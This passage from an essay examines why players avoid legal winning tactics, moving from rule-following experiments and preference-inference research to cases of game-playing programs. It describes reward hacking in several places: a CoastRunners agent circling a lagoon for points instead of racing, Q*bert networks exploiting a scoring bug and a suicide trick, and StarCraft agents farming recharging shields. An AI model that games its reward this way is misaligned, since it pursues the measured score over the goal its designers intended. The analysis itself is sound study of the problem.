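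The own goal broke no rule. Conventionalists can say little about it, because soccer players had never needed a convention about deliberate own goals. Simon and Russell could say that it defeated the point of soccer, which is to get the ball into the other team's net. But the point of a tournament is to find out which teams are better, and by that standard the fault lay with the organizers, who had made a 2–2 draw more valuable than a 2–1 win.

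These matches show that some players will break the spirit of a match if a tournament gives them enough reason to. They don't show how many would, because nobody hears about the teams that noticed such an opportunity and decided against it. The Barbadian players may also have had no R to overcome, if they saw the match only as a means of reaching the finals.

### Experiments on rules

Players in real matches can have several reasons for avoiding a tactic, and experiments can remove some of the others. In 1963 the sociologist Harold Garfinkel published a study in which experimenters played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The experimenter let the other player go first, then erased that player's mark, moved it to another square, and made his or her own mark as if nothing unusual had happened. In about 250 games, most players objected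 or demanded an explanation. Those who decided the experimenter was joking or playing a new game tended to be less upset.

People who explain noughts and crosses to a child rarely mention that players mustn't move each other's marks. Garfinkel's players relied on an understanding that they had probably never put into words, which suggests that a game consists of more than its written rules. In *Constituting Games*, Kew (1990) builds on Garfinkel's work to make a similar argument about games in general.

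But the experiment looked at how people react to a strange move, not whether they would give up a winning one. Moving an opponent's mark is also much closer to cheating than to exploiting a gap in the rules. An opponent who kept playing for a draw with dull but ordinary moves might not have annoyed anyone.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tested whether people obey a rule when they have nothing to fear from breaking it. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. They read in the instructions that they would earn the most by going as fast as possible, and that "the rule is to wait at the stop light until it turns green." Waiting cost them about half of their money. They were alone and anonymous, and passing the red light hurt nobody and brought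 no punishment.

Of the 4,970 people in one version, 70% waited. In another version, participants first had to answer questions that made the cost of waiting obvious, and 58% of 2,762 people still waited.

Many of them seem to have cared about what others would do or think, even though nobody was watching. In a follow-up, people said whether they would wait depending on how many of the other participants did. 28.5% said they would wait if hardly anyone else did, and 56% if most others did. One in five would wait whatever the others did, and about one in three never would.

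Gächter and colleagues also let some participants watch recordings of others doing the task. 77% waited at the light when they had nobody to watch, compared with 55% after seeing six people out of six jump it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, also found that seeing others break a rule leads to more rule-breaking. The second badminton match fits this pattern, although the Chinese pair's loss also gave the later pairs a practical reason to try to lose too.

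Another set of participants answered questions about the cost, then faced consequences for jumping the light. In the basic task, 55% waited. When jumping canceled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. Adding a 10% chance that jumpers would lose all their money made almost no difference, while a 90% chance raised the figure to 78%. Most of those who waited under the 90% threat would probably have waited without the threat.

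Fear of punishment can't explain why anyone waited in the basic task. About a quarter of participants in that task would have waited regardless of what others did or thought.

The results are weaker evidence about the spirit of the rules. People who waited at the traffic light were obeying the text of a rule that served no purpose, while a captain who declines to roll the last ball along the ground gives up something the text allows. Participants also had no opponent. Those who waited lost a little money, but a player who holds back may lose to someone who doesn't, which could make restraint feel more foolish or more admirable.

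Research on loopholes comes closer to the kind of choice Chappell made. A person uses a loophole by doing what someone said but not what they wanted. A child whose parent says to put a tablet down might lay it on the floor and keep watching. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) surveyed 260 parents about 425 children for *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* and found that such behavior was common and varied. They propose that people turn to loopholes when their goals conflict with someone else's but they are under pressure to cooperate. A workshop version, *Loopholes*, reports that children start using loopholes at around five or six.

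Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) note in *Skirting the Sacred* that, in their earlier work, adults and children expected milder consequences for using a loophole than for openly disobeying. The 2023 study found that people judge a loophole to be worse when it also involves a moral violation.

If players think the same way, a captain should expect less trouble for a legal trick than for cheating. The official responses to the two best-known cases fit this expectation, since the Australian board did nothing to the Chappells, while badminton's federation disqualified players who had broken a written code. The public response to the underarm ball fits less well, unless people saw it as a moral violation, as Muldoon's talk of cowardice suggests.

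Opponents in a match might also forgive a loophole more easily than a parent would, because they expect each other to look for every advantage, whereas a parent expects a child to cooperate. Researchers could test this by giving three groups of players different versions of the same match, in which a team wins with an ordinary tactic, with a legal trick, or by breaking a rule. If the players judged the trick much like the ordinary tactic, they would be treating the written rules as all that mattered.

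## How to tell which reason is at work

Mara and Ned, two members of the invented club, always attack and never wall. Mara wrongly believes that walling wins 48% of games. Ned knows that it wins 56%, but he thinks the game is meant to be a fight, and his reluctance, R, is 8. Although their reasons differ, both give walling a score of 48 and attacking a score of 50, so both attack.

An observer who sees only Ned's and Mara's games can infer only that 100q − C is less than 50 for each of them, where q is the chance of winning that the player believes walling gives and C is the total of the player's drawbacks. Many combinations of q and C fit. Someone who assumes that players care only about winning will set C to zero and conclude that both players underrate walling, which is true only of Ned. Someone who assumes that players know the true odds will set q to 0.56 and conclude that both have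 drawbacks of more than 6 points, which is true only of Mara.

Economists call this the identification problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer what people want from what they do. When people's goal is clear enough, researchers can infer their beliefs instead. Anderson and colleagues, for example, used professional tennis players' choices of where to serve to estimate how the players thought each direction affected their chance of winning the game. They assumed that a server cares only about winning the game, which is reasonable because few people have strong feelings about whether a serve should go left or right. Researchers who made the same assumption about underhand free throws would mistake players' embarrassment for a misjudgment of the odds.

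### Why watching longer doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even unlimited observation of a person's behavior isn't enough to infer what the person wants without further assumptions, so an observer couldn't tell Mara and Ned apart just by watching them for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann split behavior into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the procedure that turns those wants into actions, including all the person's biases and mistakes.

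They then suppose that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even so, any behavior fits any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior. So Mara's attacking is compatible with wanting to win, wanting to lose, or wanting nothing.

The obvious reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations of Mara's play do about as well as any explanation can:

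- She wants nothing, and her planner attacks regardless.
- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and her planner takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and her planner takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward.

These explanations are short because they contain little beyond a description of Mara's behavior, which every explanation has to reproduce. A sensible account is longer because it also has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are.

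We can't even use simplicity to distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite. Suppose we reverse Ned's scores, so that attacking is worth −50 to him and walling −48, and he always picks the option with the lowest score. He still attacks, and the description is hardly longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument has two weak points. Their simplicity results depend on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody knows how to define exactly. They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones.

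People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that motives are unknowable. They infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions," although the term doesn't refer to norms about how to play.

In one example, a poker player named Alice has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confident play that he has an even better hand. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell which reason is at work. So might someone who saw what she did when she knew Bob's cards, but that person would already be assuming a lot about how people think.

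An observer can learn a lot about Mara and Ned's reasons by changing their circumstances, assuming that players usually do what they think will get them what they want, mostly believe good evidence, and keep the same motives when their circumstances change.

### Putting ignorance into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that makes assumptions of this kind explicit. It watches somebody walk through a small neighborhood to a donut store, a vegetarian cafe or a noodle shop. The program considers many possible people, who differ in how much they like each place, what they believe about which places are open, how strongly they favor immediate pleasure, whether they foresee their own weakness, and how randomly they choose. It then applies Bayes' rule:

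P(person | path) ∝ P(path | person) × P(person)

A guess about what a player is like is more likely to be right if such a player would probably have taken the observed path, and if the guess was plausible to begin with.

Someone who takes a long route to the vegetarian cafe may be avoiding the temptation of the donut store on the direct route, or may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program assigns a probability to each explanation.

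In another test, the person ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. A program that left out temptation would have inferred that the person preferred donuts, because the person chose them more often.

Evans and colleagues had to choose which possible failings to include and how likely each one was at the start. They also assumed that people choose fairly sensibly apart from those failings. A program like this that left out fear of ridicule would attribute an embarrassed basketball player's choices to a failing it did include. Agreement with human judges shows that the program's reasoning is somewhat like people's, but both could be wrong, and Evans and colleagues say the field needs another standard.

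*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a program on behavior from tasks where people's goals are already known, so that it learns to infer goals directly from behavior. In the club, the examples might include Ned's anonymous games for money, where he has little to care about except winning. Players who are still improving need a different method, because a beginner's choices are a poor guide to what the beginner wants. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that such a person gets closer to good play over time. They prove that some methods can then infer the person's goals with a guaranteed level of accuracy, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

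Bayes' rule also shows why a change in circumstances can reveal more than watching more games. Suppose a club member never walls, and an observer thinks ignorance and principle are equally likely explanations. Twenty more games of attacking leave the odds at 50–50, because the member would attack under either explanation. The observer then shows the member convincing evidence that walling wins 56% of games. If 80% of ignorant players would switch and only 10% of principled ones would, a switch raises the probability of ignorance to 89% (0.8 ÷ 0.9). A refusal lowers it to 18% (0.2 ÷ 1.1). The 80% and 10% are assumptions too, but the observer could test them on other players.

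### Six changes and what they predict

The next table shows how a player who avoids a tactic for a single reason should respond to each of six changes. "Starts" means the player starts using the tactic.

| Reason for avoiding the tactic | Prove that it wins | Hide the player's identity | Raise the prize | Automate the work | Permit it explicitly | Let opponents use it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
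| It loses for this player | No honest proof exists | No change | No change | No change, unless poor execution was the problem | No change | No lasting change |
| The player hasn't found it or underrates it | Starts | No change | May search and find it | No change | Starts only if the ruling brings it to mind | Starts after seeing it win |
| Ridicule or retaliation | No change, unless it persuades critics | Starts | Starts if the prize is big enough | No change | Starts if critics accept the ruling | Starts as critics get used to it |
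| Blame for losing in an unusual way | Starts if it persuades critics | Starts | Unclear, since blame may grow too | No change | Little change | Starts once the tactic seems normal |
| Distaste | No change | No change | Starts if the prize is big enough | No change | No change | No change, unless the game is already ugly |
| Effort or boredom | No change | No change | Starts if the prize is big enough | Starts | No change | No change, unless the game is already tedious |
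| Spirit of the rules | No change | Mostly no change | Starts if the prize is big enough, but never if R is an absolute bar | No change | Starts if the player accepts the ruling | Starts if the player's restraint depends on others' |

If players start walling when the prize goes up, that alone is weak evidence of why they didn't do it before. A player who disliked walling because it was ugly or drew mockery might put up with that for a bigger prize. A player who had never thought of walling might search harder for ways to win, spend a month studying with a program, and discover it.

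It is better to prove to players that the tactic wins before raising the prize, so that they have nothing left to discover. The prize at which they agree to use it then measures how much the drawbacks matter to them. If walling adds 6 percentage points to the chance of winning, and a player refuses to wall when a win is worth 150 points but agrees at 200, the drawbacks come to between 9 and 12 points. This assumes that the drawbacks stay the same, but a big prize can attract a bigger audience and more mockery.

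To separate ignorance from fear of what others think, the proof that a tactic wins should be shown to the player in private. AlphaGo's public games with the early 3-3 invasion, for example, persuaded both Go professionals and the people who might have mocked them, so the effect of those games can't show which reason had held the professionals back. A player who still doesn't switch after a private proof may simply not trust it.

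Hiding a player's identity does most to reduce the fear of ridicule and blame. An unnamed pupil of Rick Barry's went through something close to this test in reverse when he shot underhand in practice and then stopped when he rejoined his team. But anonymity may also weaken a player's concern for the spirit of the game, if it makes the opponent seem less like a person who is owed a decent contest.

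A program that takes over the work may also do it better than the player could. If a club member starts to wall once a program helps, they might have avoided it before because they didn't want four hours of shuffling, or because they couldn't build a sound wall. A test for boredom alone should limit the program to moves that the member could easily have made without help.

Explicit permission can draw attention to a tactic that players had never considered. It can also fail to change the minds of players who object on principle. In 2022, cricket's lawmakers stopped listing the run-out of a non-striker under the law on unfair play, but some captains still withdrew their appeals afterwards. The table does not distinguish a captain who objects on principle from one who merely dislikes the dismissal. To tell them apart, an observer would have to ask whether the captain thinks other teams should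 also refuse to use it.

One test is whether players start using a tactic after their opponents do. If they do, there are several possible reasons: they have seen that it works, critics have got used to it, or they were holding back only because others were. The test is most useful with anonymous players who already know the tactic wins, because it then mainly shows whether their restraint depends on other people's.

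Testing one reason at a time can mislead when a player has more than one. Suppose a player knows that walling adds 6 points, but expects mockery that matters as much to them as 5 points and has a separate reluctance to wall that matters just as much. Removing either reason leaves only 5 points against walling, so the player walls, and the removed reason looks like the whole explanation. If each reason mattered as much as 7 points, removing just one would change nothing, and an observer who tried them separately might conclude that neither mattered.

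The order of the tests matters too, because a player who has seen a proof will still remember it in later tests. Researchers could avoid this problem by randomly giving each player one change or a combination of changes, and comparing them with players who got none.

### The Eagles' push play

Real leagues rarely change one thing at a time. The Philadelphia Eagles, a professional American football team, use a play commonly called the "tush push" when they need only a yard or so. The quarterback takes the ball and drives forward behind his linemen while teammates shove him from behind.

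The NFL dropped its ban on pushing a ball carrier in the mid-2000s, but no team used the play regularly until 2022. That season, the Philadelphia Eagles ran it 39 times, the Buffalo Bills 26 times, and the other 30 teams a combined 36 times.

The Eagles succeeded on more than 81% of their tush push attempts in 2024, but on only 21 of 33 (63.6%) in 2025, according to On3's *UFL votes to ban 'tush push'*. If their true success rate had stayed at 81%, they would have done that badly only about 1.5% of the time, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the drop. NBC Sports' *Eagles want to get back to being dominant in the tush push* reports that the league's rate fell less, from 82% in 2022–2024 to 76.8% in 2025.

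From 2022 to 2024, the Eagles and the Bills succeeded at the play 87% of the time, and all other teams 71%. In 2025, however, other teams seem to have done better than the Eagles. On3 counts 112 attempts across the league, and a 76.8% success rate means 86 of them worked. Subtracting the Eagles' 21 of 33 leaves 65 of 79, or 82%, for the other teams, if the two outlets counted the same plays.

Even an 82% success rate doesn't prove that the push is a winning tactic for those teams. To judge that, they would need to know how often their other plays would have worked in the same situations, and coaches presumably choose the push when they expect it to succeed.

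The Green Bay Packers proposed banning the play in 2025, citing safety. Their coach, Matt LaFleur, had said it was "not a football play," and the broadcaster Colin Cowherd called it "not great television" in a clip in Fox Sports' *2026 NFL Rule Changes*. In May 2025, the owners voted 22–10 for the ban, but it needed 24 votes to pass.

No team proposed a ban in 2026, so the tush push is still legal in the NFL. The UFL, a smaller professional league, banned it for its 2026 season. The Eagles' new offensive coordinator, Sean Mannion, said in August that the team would keep using it, according to 6abc's *Eagles will 'lean into' tush push, new OC Sean Mannion says* (2026).

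For the years before 2022, the evidence best fits ignorance. The play had been legal for well over a decade without becoming common. Once the Eagles showed how well it worked, other teams quickly tried it, and 28 of the league's 32 teams had attempted some version by the end of 2024.

That doesn't explain why most teams still used it so rarely. In the 2025 season, the 31 other teams averaged about two and a half attempts each. They may have been less able to make it work. The Eagles had an unusually heavy line and a quarterback who could squat 600 pounds, and the success rates from 2022 to 2024 suggest that few teams could match them. The 2025 figures weaken this explanation, unless the other teams succeeded only because they chose their moments so carefully.

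Another possible reason is fear of injury. John Lynch, the general manager of the San Francisco 49ers, told reporters that teams don't want to put their quarterbacks in such situations. In 2025, several teams, including Green Bay, had a tight end take the ball instead of the quarterback. This is a little like the automation test, because someone else does the dangerous part. Using a tight end fits concern for the quarterback, but a coach might also think a bigger player will gain the yard more often.

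A coach might worry about injury for several reasons. A hurt quarterback makes a team less likely to win later games, so even a coach who cares only about winning might avoid the push. A coach might also fear blame for the injury or simply not want a player to get hurt. The league's statement that nobody was injured on the play in 2024 is weak evidence that it is safe. A play that injured someone once in every 100 attempts on average would still have about a 36% chance of causing no injuries in that season's 101 attempts.

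The aesthetic objections seem to come more from spectators than from players. In one poll after the 2025 season, 53% of readers wanted the play gone, but in another, about 84% of NFL players opposed a ban. Support for a ban was lower among defensive players than offensive ones, which is surprising if players see the push as unfair to the defense. It is hard to tell whether LaFleur's remark expressed distaste or a belief about the spirit of the rules, but his team used a version of the play anyway.

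Green Bay's decision to use the play doesn't show that its safety argument was insincere. A team can want everyone to give up a tactic and still use it while its rivals do, just as both members who disliked walls scored more by walling. By the time Green Bay adopted its version, the owners had declined to ban the play, opponents were using it, and the Eagles had won a championship with it, so nobody can say which of these changed the team's mind.

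The owners' votes are also hard to interpret, because a ban would have hurt the Eagles most. Interest in a ban faded in 2026, even though the push was no safer or prettier and teams had used it more often in 2025 than in 2024. Rich McKay, who chairs the league's competition committee, said there was "less talk about it in the football community." The loss of interest suggests that some of the opposition came from how well the play had worked for the Eagles. But the Green Bay executive who wrote the proposal had also retired, and teams that had started to use the play had less reason to ban it.

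The Eagles themselves may now have a reason to avoid the play. Their coach, Nick Sirianni, said they would have to dominate with it again or "find new avenues." If they give it up because defenses have learned to stop it, they will be avoiding a tactic that no longer wins.

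## Mistaking limits of ability for norms when comparing humans and machines

Suppose the invented club admits a program that someone has trained only to win. It walls in every game and keeps winning, while the members go on attacking. A visitor might conclude that the club has a norm against walling and that nobody told the program about it. The visitor's argument has five steps:

1. A program trained only to win uses the tactic.
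2. People don't use it.
3. People could have used it.
4. So people are obeying a norm against it.
5. So the program's reward signal left that norm out.

*Game-Making*, an essay about machine learning, warns against letting programs win with legal moves that players avoid because other players, coaches and fans hate them. Its sports examples are hitting a batter with a pitch and exaggerating an injury. But some players do use these tactics and other people complain about it, so we know that people are able to use them and that many object. When a program uses a tactic that no person has tried, we don't know whether people could use it or whether they would object to it.

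The third step is false if people never found the tactic or couldn't carry it out. Amateurs didn't use the ring attack against KataGo before 2022 because they had never heard of it. Go players who avoided the early 3-3 invasion had misjudged it.

People who could have used a tactic may have avoided it for a reason other than a norm. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances between European powers before World War I. Meta's program Diplodocus plays a version without conversation. As Germany, usually an army power, it built mostly fleets and left its western border weak, which worked only if France didn't attack. Most French players didn't attack, because they didn't see a German navy as a threat to them.

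Zijlstra suspects that he would get better results on average if he copied this opening, but he doesn't play it because he hates the risk of throwing away a game that he would otherwise do well in. He isn't resisting the program's ideas in general, since he has copied another of its habits, pushing for areas that are easy to defend instead of protecting his home territory. He also doesn't mention anyone who would disapprove of the opening.

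### One hundred machine tactics

Suppose researchers find 100 winning tactics that a program uses but people never use. People haven't discovered 70 of them, can't carry out 20, and avoid 10 because of a norm. The researchers publish all 100 with evidence that the tactics win, then wait to see which ones people start using. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Why people weren't using the tactic | Tactics | Share adopted after disclosure | Adopted | Still unused |
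|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered | 70 | 80% | 56 | 14 |
| Beyond human execution | 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 |
| Breaks a norm | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 58.5 | 41.5 |

(The half tactics are averages. The two adopted tactics in the second row are ones that a few people manage with enough practice.)

Before disclosure, someone who attributes a tactic's absence to a norm is right 10% of the time. After disclosure, norms explain 9.5 of the 41.5 tactics that people still don't use, or 23%. If the researchers also exclude the 18 tactics that people can't carry out, the share rises to 40%.

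Even after both checks, a norm is still not the most likely explanation. People have now heard about the other 14 tactics but haven't taken them up. They may not understand why the tactics work, as seems to have happened to Korean Go professionals after AlphaGo's victory, or they may feel as Zijlstra does about the German fleet.

Disclosing a tactic to players works well for distinguishing norms from ignorance, because a tactic that breaks a norm has a 95% chance of staying unused, compared with 20% for one that players hadn't discovered. It hardly helps distinguish norms from inability, because a tactic that players can't carry out has a 90% chance of staying unused. Researchers need a different test for that, such as slowing the program down.

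The result also depends on how much players learn from what the researchers publish. If players adopted only half of the previously undiscovered tactics, 35 of those would remain unused. Norms would then explain only 15% of the unused tactics, or 21% if the researchers excluded tactics that humans cannot execute.

Asking whether players object to a tactic would help more. Suppose players say that 80% of the tactics that break a norm would wrong an opponent, and say the same of 10% of the undiscovered ones. They would then object to about nine of the 23.5 tactics left after the first two checks, and 84% of those would break a norm.

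A designer who skipped these checks might assume that people had a norm against all 100 tactics. Penalizing the program for using any of them would then take away 90 legitimate tactics to prevent 10 violations.

Nobody knows the proportions in a real game, and some tactics belong in more than one row. Poker players had long ignored overbets because they associated them with bad players. During the 2017 match against Libratus, the professionals received a log each evening of the hands the program had held. Afterward, they said they would overbet more, and Dharna and colleagues report that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

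But Libratus also split its bets among three, four or five different sizes. Daniel McAulay, one of the players it beat, said that "no human has the ability to do that" (Scharre, 2023, *AI's Inhuman Advantage*). So people could copy the big bets but not the exact mixture of sizes.

### AlphaStar's speed and precision

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and command hundreds of units in real time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes how a program of that name beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, five games to none each. StarCraft players then argued about whether AlphaStar had better ideas or just better control.

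DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had better strategy than its human opponents, MaNa and TLO. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and its average reaction time was 350 milliseconds. Five days later, DeepMind added that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his count and that AlphaStar's bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

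The bursts matter because an average can hide them. Suppose a program makes 1,500 actions a minute during a 30-second battle and 213 a minute for the rest of a ten-minute game. It averages 277, the same as AlphaStar, but fights at a speed no person could match. *StarCraft II* (2017) says that people typically make between 30 and 300 actions a minute and that professionals often spike above 500.

Whether a tactic works can also depend on how precisely a player controls the units. A reader's comment on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that a big army of units called Stalkers shouldn't beat a big army of Immortals, but can if someone controls the Stalkers well enough. A professional who doesn't send Stalkers against Immortals is making a good decision, because a human probably couldn't control them well enough to win.

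AlphaStar also had a better view in those ten games. It could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to keep moving a camera. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move the camera too, and MaNa beat it in a live match. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar lost as soon as one of its superhuman advantages was gone. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on whether contests between people and programs are fair, also notes the camera change. But MaNa won only a single game against the new version, which DeepMind had trained for only seven days. In DeepMind's internal ratings, it was almost as strong as a version with the full view.

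DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than speed or its view of the map, but still tightened the limits for the next version. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that StarCraft was designed with human limits in mind, so removing those limits changes the game. They made the program use the camera and capped its actions so that its fastest bursts were well below those of human players. It still reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races, and ranked above 99.8% of rated players.

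Some differences remained. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun in *We spoke to Google about their AI* that the program perceives the game as numbers, which isn't how a person sees it.

Limiting a program to human speed directly tests whether people could have used its tactics. If a tactic still wins under the limit, lack of speed doesn't explain why people avoid it. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) reports such a test of programs that play capture the flag. Average response times of up to 375 milliseconds didn't affect their chance of winning. At 448 milliseconds, they won 85% of games.

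Vinyals and colleagues varied the cap on AlphaStar's speed in a simplified version of its training. Lowering the cap made the program much weaker. Raising it also made the program weaker, perhaps because the program focused on perfecting battles and learned fewer strategies. People may therefore learn less from a program with superhuman speed than from a slower one.

Human players could easily copy some of what AlphaStar did, such as building more workers than its bases seemed to need. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* lists this among decisions that were questionable "by human pro standards." Those standards are opinions about what wins, and building extra workers doesn't seem to wrong an opponent. TLO said AlphaStar had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of, so at least some of its play belongs with the undiscovered tactics.

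Early in training, AlphaStar's agents favored quick surprise attacks that DeepMind calls "cheesy." As training went on, the agents abandoned these attacks because they were too risky against opponents who had learned how to respond. Nobody had told the agents that the attacks were cheesy. Human players may avoid such attacks for the same reason, though an observer who heard players use that word might assume that they do so out of decency.

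AlphaStar wasn't trained only to win, though. It began by imitating records of human games, and later training penalized it for straying too far from what it had learned from them. If AlphaStar and human players both avoid a tactic, the program may have learned to avoid it from those games.

### Q*bert and the boat that never finished

In the Atari game Q*bert, a character hops from platform to platform while enemies chase it. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained programs to play it using an evolution strategy. They made 798 slightly different copies of a neural network, had each copy play a game, combined the 50 that scored best into a new network, and repeated the process with the new network.

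One of the resulting networks finished the first level and then jumped around, seemingly at random. The platforms started blinking and the score shot up to nearly a million, but the game didn't move on to the second level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't know why. Even this network often failed to trigger the effect, and it scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games. The final networks from two other training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points.

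MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that’s by cheating* (2018) called this an underhanded trick. The word "cheating" suggests that people know about the bug and choose not to use it. More likely, most players had never seen it, since it appears only after a strange series of jumps, and even then not reliably. The jumps are ordinary joystick moves, so a person who knew the right ones could perhaps make them.

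A community can also have a norm that covers tactics nobody has found yet. If Q*bert players think that using any bug is wrong, they would reject this one when they learned about it. The tactic would have been forbidden even before anyone discovered it, and it would count among the 14 undiscovered tactics in the example that people still don't use after disclosure. We can't assume that Q*bert players think this, though, because Street Fighter players accepted a bug that made Custom Combos far more dangerous.

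Another network learned to wait until an enemy was right beside it and then jump off the platform, and the enemy followed it over the edge. The character lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so the network did this over and over. According to MIT Technology Review, the trick allowed the program to progress through the game, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues say that the program lost interest in completing the level. A person could probably do this too. People may never have noticed the trick, may find it boring, or may want to see the next level, and we can't tell which from the scores.

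The boat-racing game CoastRunners involves a different kind of mistake, because there the first step of the argument fails. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that players score points by hitting targets along the course and get no direct reward for progressing around it. OpenAI trained a program on the score and assumed it would learn to race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

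The program had learned to collect points by circling, which doesn't win the race, so people who want to finish first have an obvious reason not to copy it. The 20% may not mean much either if the human players were trying to finish.

Agreeing on what counts as winning is different from agreeing not to win in a certain way. Finishing the race is arguably a shared understanding of the first kind, which the reward left out. OpenAI calls it the goal of the game "as understood by most humans." A lone player who circled the lagoon all afternoon would wrong nobody, though the behavior might seem odd. The designers had measured the wrong thing, like the onlooker who judged card tactics by average points instead of games won.

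DeepMind (2020) describes the same boat as a case of reward shaping, in which designers give a program small extra rewards to help it learn. But in OpenAI's own account, the points came from the game.

The reward also caused problems in a set of StarCraft battles that researchers designed for teams of programs. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the programs were rewarded for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that slowly recharge. The programs let the shields recover and then shot at the units again instead of finishing them off. Good players avoid this without needing a norm against it.

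OpenAI suggests that a program could learn the real goal from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the course. That should work for the boat race, but the program would also learn to overlook the tactics that people overlook, as AlphaStar may have done.

### When a violation looks like skill

People can also mistake a norm for a limit of ability. If a program plays better than any person and uses a tactic that people don't, an admirer may attribute the tactic to superior skill, even though people are able to use it and avoid it because they think it's wrong.

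A simulated air battle shows how easily people confuse limits of ability with norms. In a competition held by DARPA, a research agency of the US military, a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced fighter pilot 15–0. According to Scharre, the program fired while the two planes were flying straight at each other. One pilot called this a "superhuman capability" and said that such shots were almost impossible for people. But training rules also forbid pilots from taking these shots, because the planes might collide.

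Pilots avoid the tactic both because they lack perfect aim and because it is banned, and either reason would be enough alone. The ban is a written safety rule meant to prevent deadly crashes, which can't happen in a simulation. Scharre notes that people often regard a program's superhuman speed and precision as unfair but celebrate its strategy.

Car racing offers a clearer example of a norm. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a program Sony built to race top players of the video game Gran Turismo. Its reward signal added points for moving along the track and passing other cars, and subtracted them for leaving the track or hitting a wall.

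Drivers are also supposed to race fairly. They accept some accidental contact, and judges called stewards decide whether anyone deserves a penalty. The written rules are vague, so the stewards consider things like how much a bump set the other driver back. The program couldn't learn this from the game, which recorded when two cars touched but not who was at fault.

Sony's researchers therefore had to add penalties for collisions. They first tried to assign blame for each one, but as they did this more precisely, stewards and test drivers increasingly found the resulting programs much too aggressive. The researchers eventually penalized the program for every collision, regardless of fault, and added extra penalties for the kinds that people would probably find unacceptable.

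The researchers also tested the program without some of these penalties. It became notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged it much too unsportsmanlike, though someone who looked only at the finishing order might have admired its boldness. Any good player can bump another car, so lack of ability doesn't explain why human players hold back. The stewards confirmed that people object to such driving, and the researchers knew exactly what the reward signal contained because they had written it. All five steps of the argument hold in this case.

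The penalty still only approximates the norm. It also applies to contact that a steward would forgive, so the program may learn to give way when a considerate human driver wouldn't.

Some of the program's collisions came from its own lack of skill, which an onlooker could mistake for ignorance of a norm. People sometimes brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the program would. A program that had raced only against copies of itself would never have seen this, and it would run into the back of the human driver's car. To prevent these crashes, Wurman and colleagues had the program practice against a variety of opponents, including earlier versions of itself and the game's slower built-in drivers. When it trained against the built-in drivers alone, it became too aggressive, and when it trained against an aggressive opponent, it stopped being competitive.

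In July 2021, four copies of Sophy lost a team event to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers had enlarged the network, improved its training and opponents, and adjusted the rewards, so the effect of better driving etiquette can't be determined from the scores. In the last race of the rematch, Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

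Much of Sophy's advantage was skill. In July, three top players also tried to beat its times alone on the track, with no other cars to bump into. They could see a "ghost" of Sophy's car as they drove, which comes close to the disclosure in the 100-tactic example. All three still lost, by 0.2 seconds on one track, 1.5 on another and 1.8 on the third. The ghost showed them which line the program took and where it braked, so they probably lacked the precision to match it, although more practice with the ghost might have helped.

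### Eurisko's fleets

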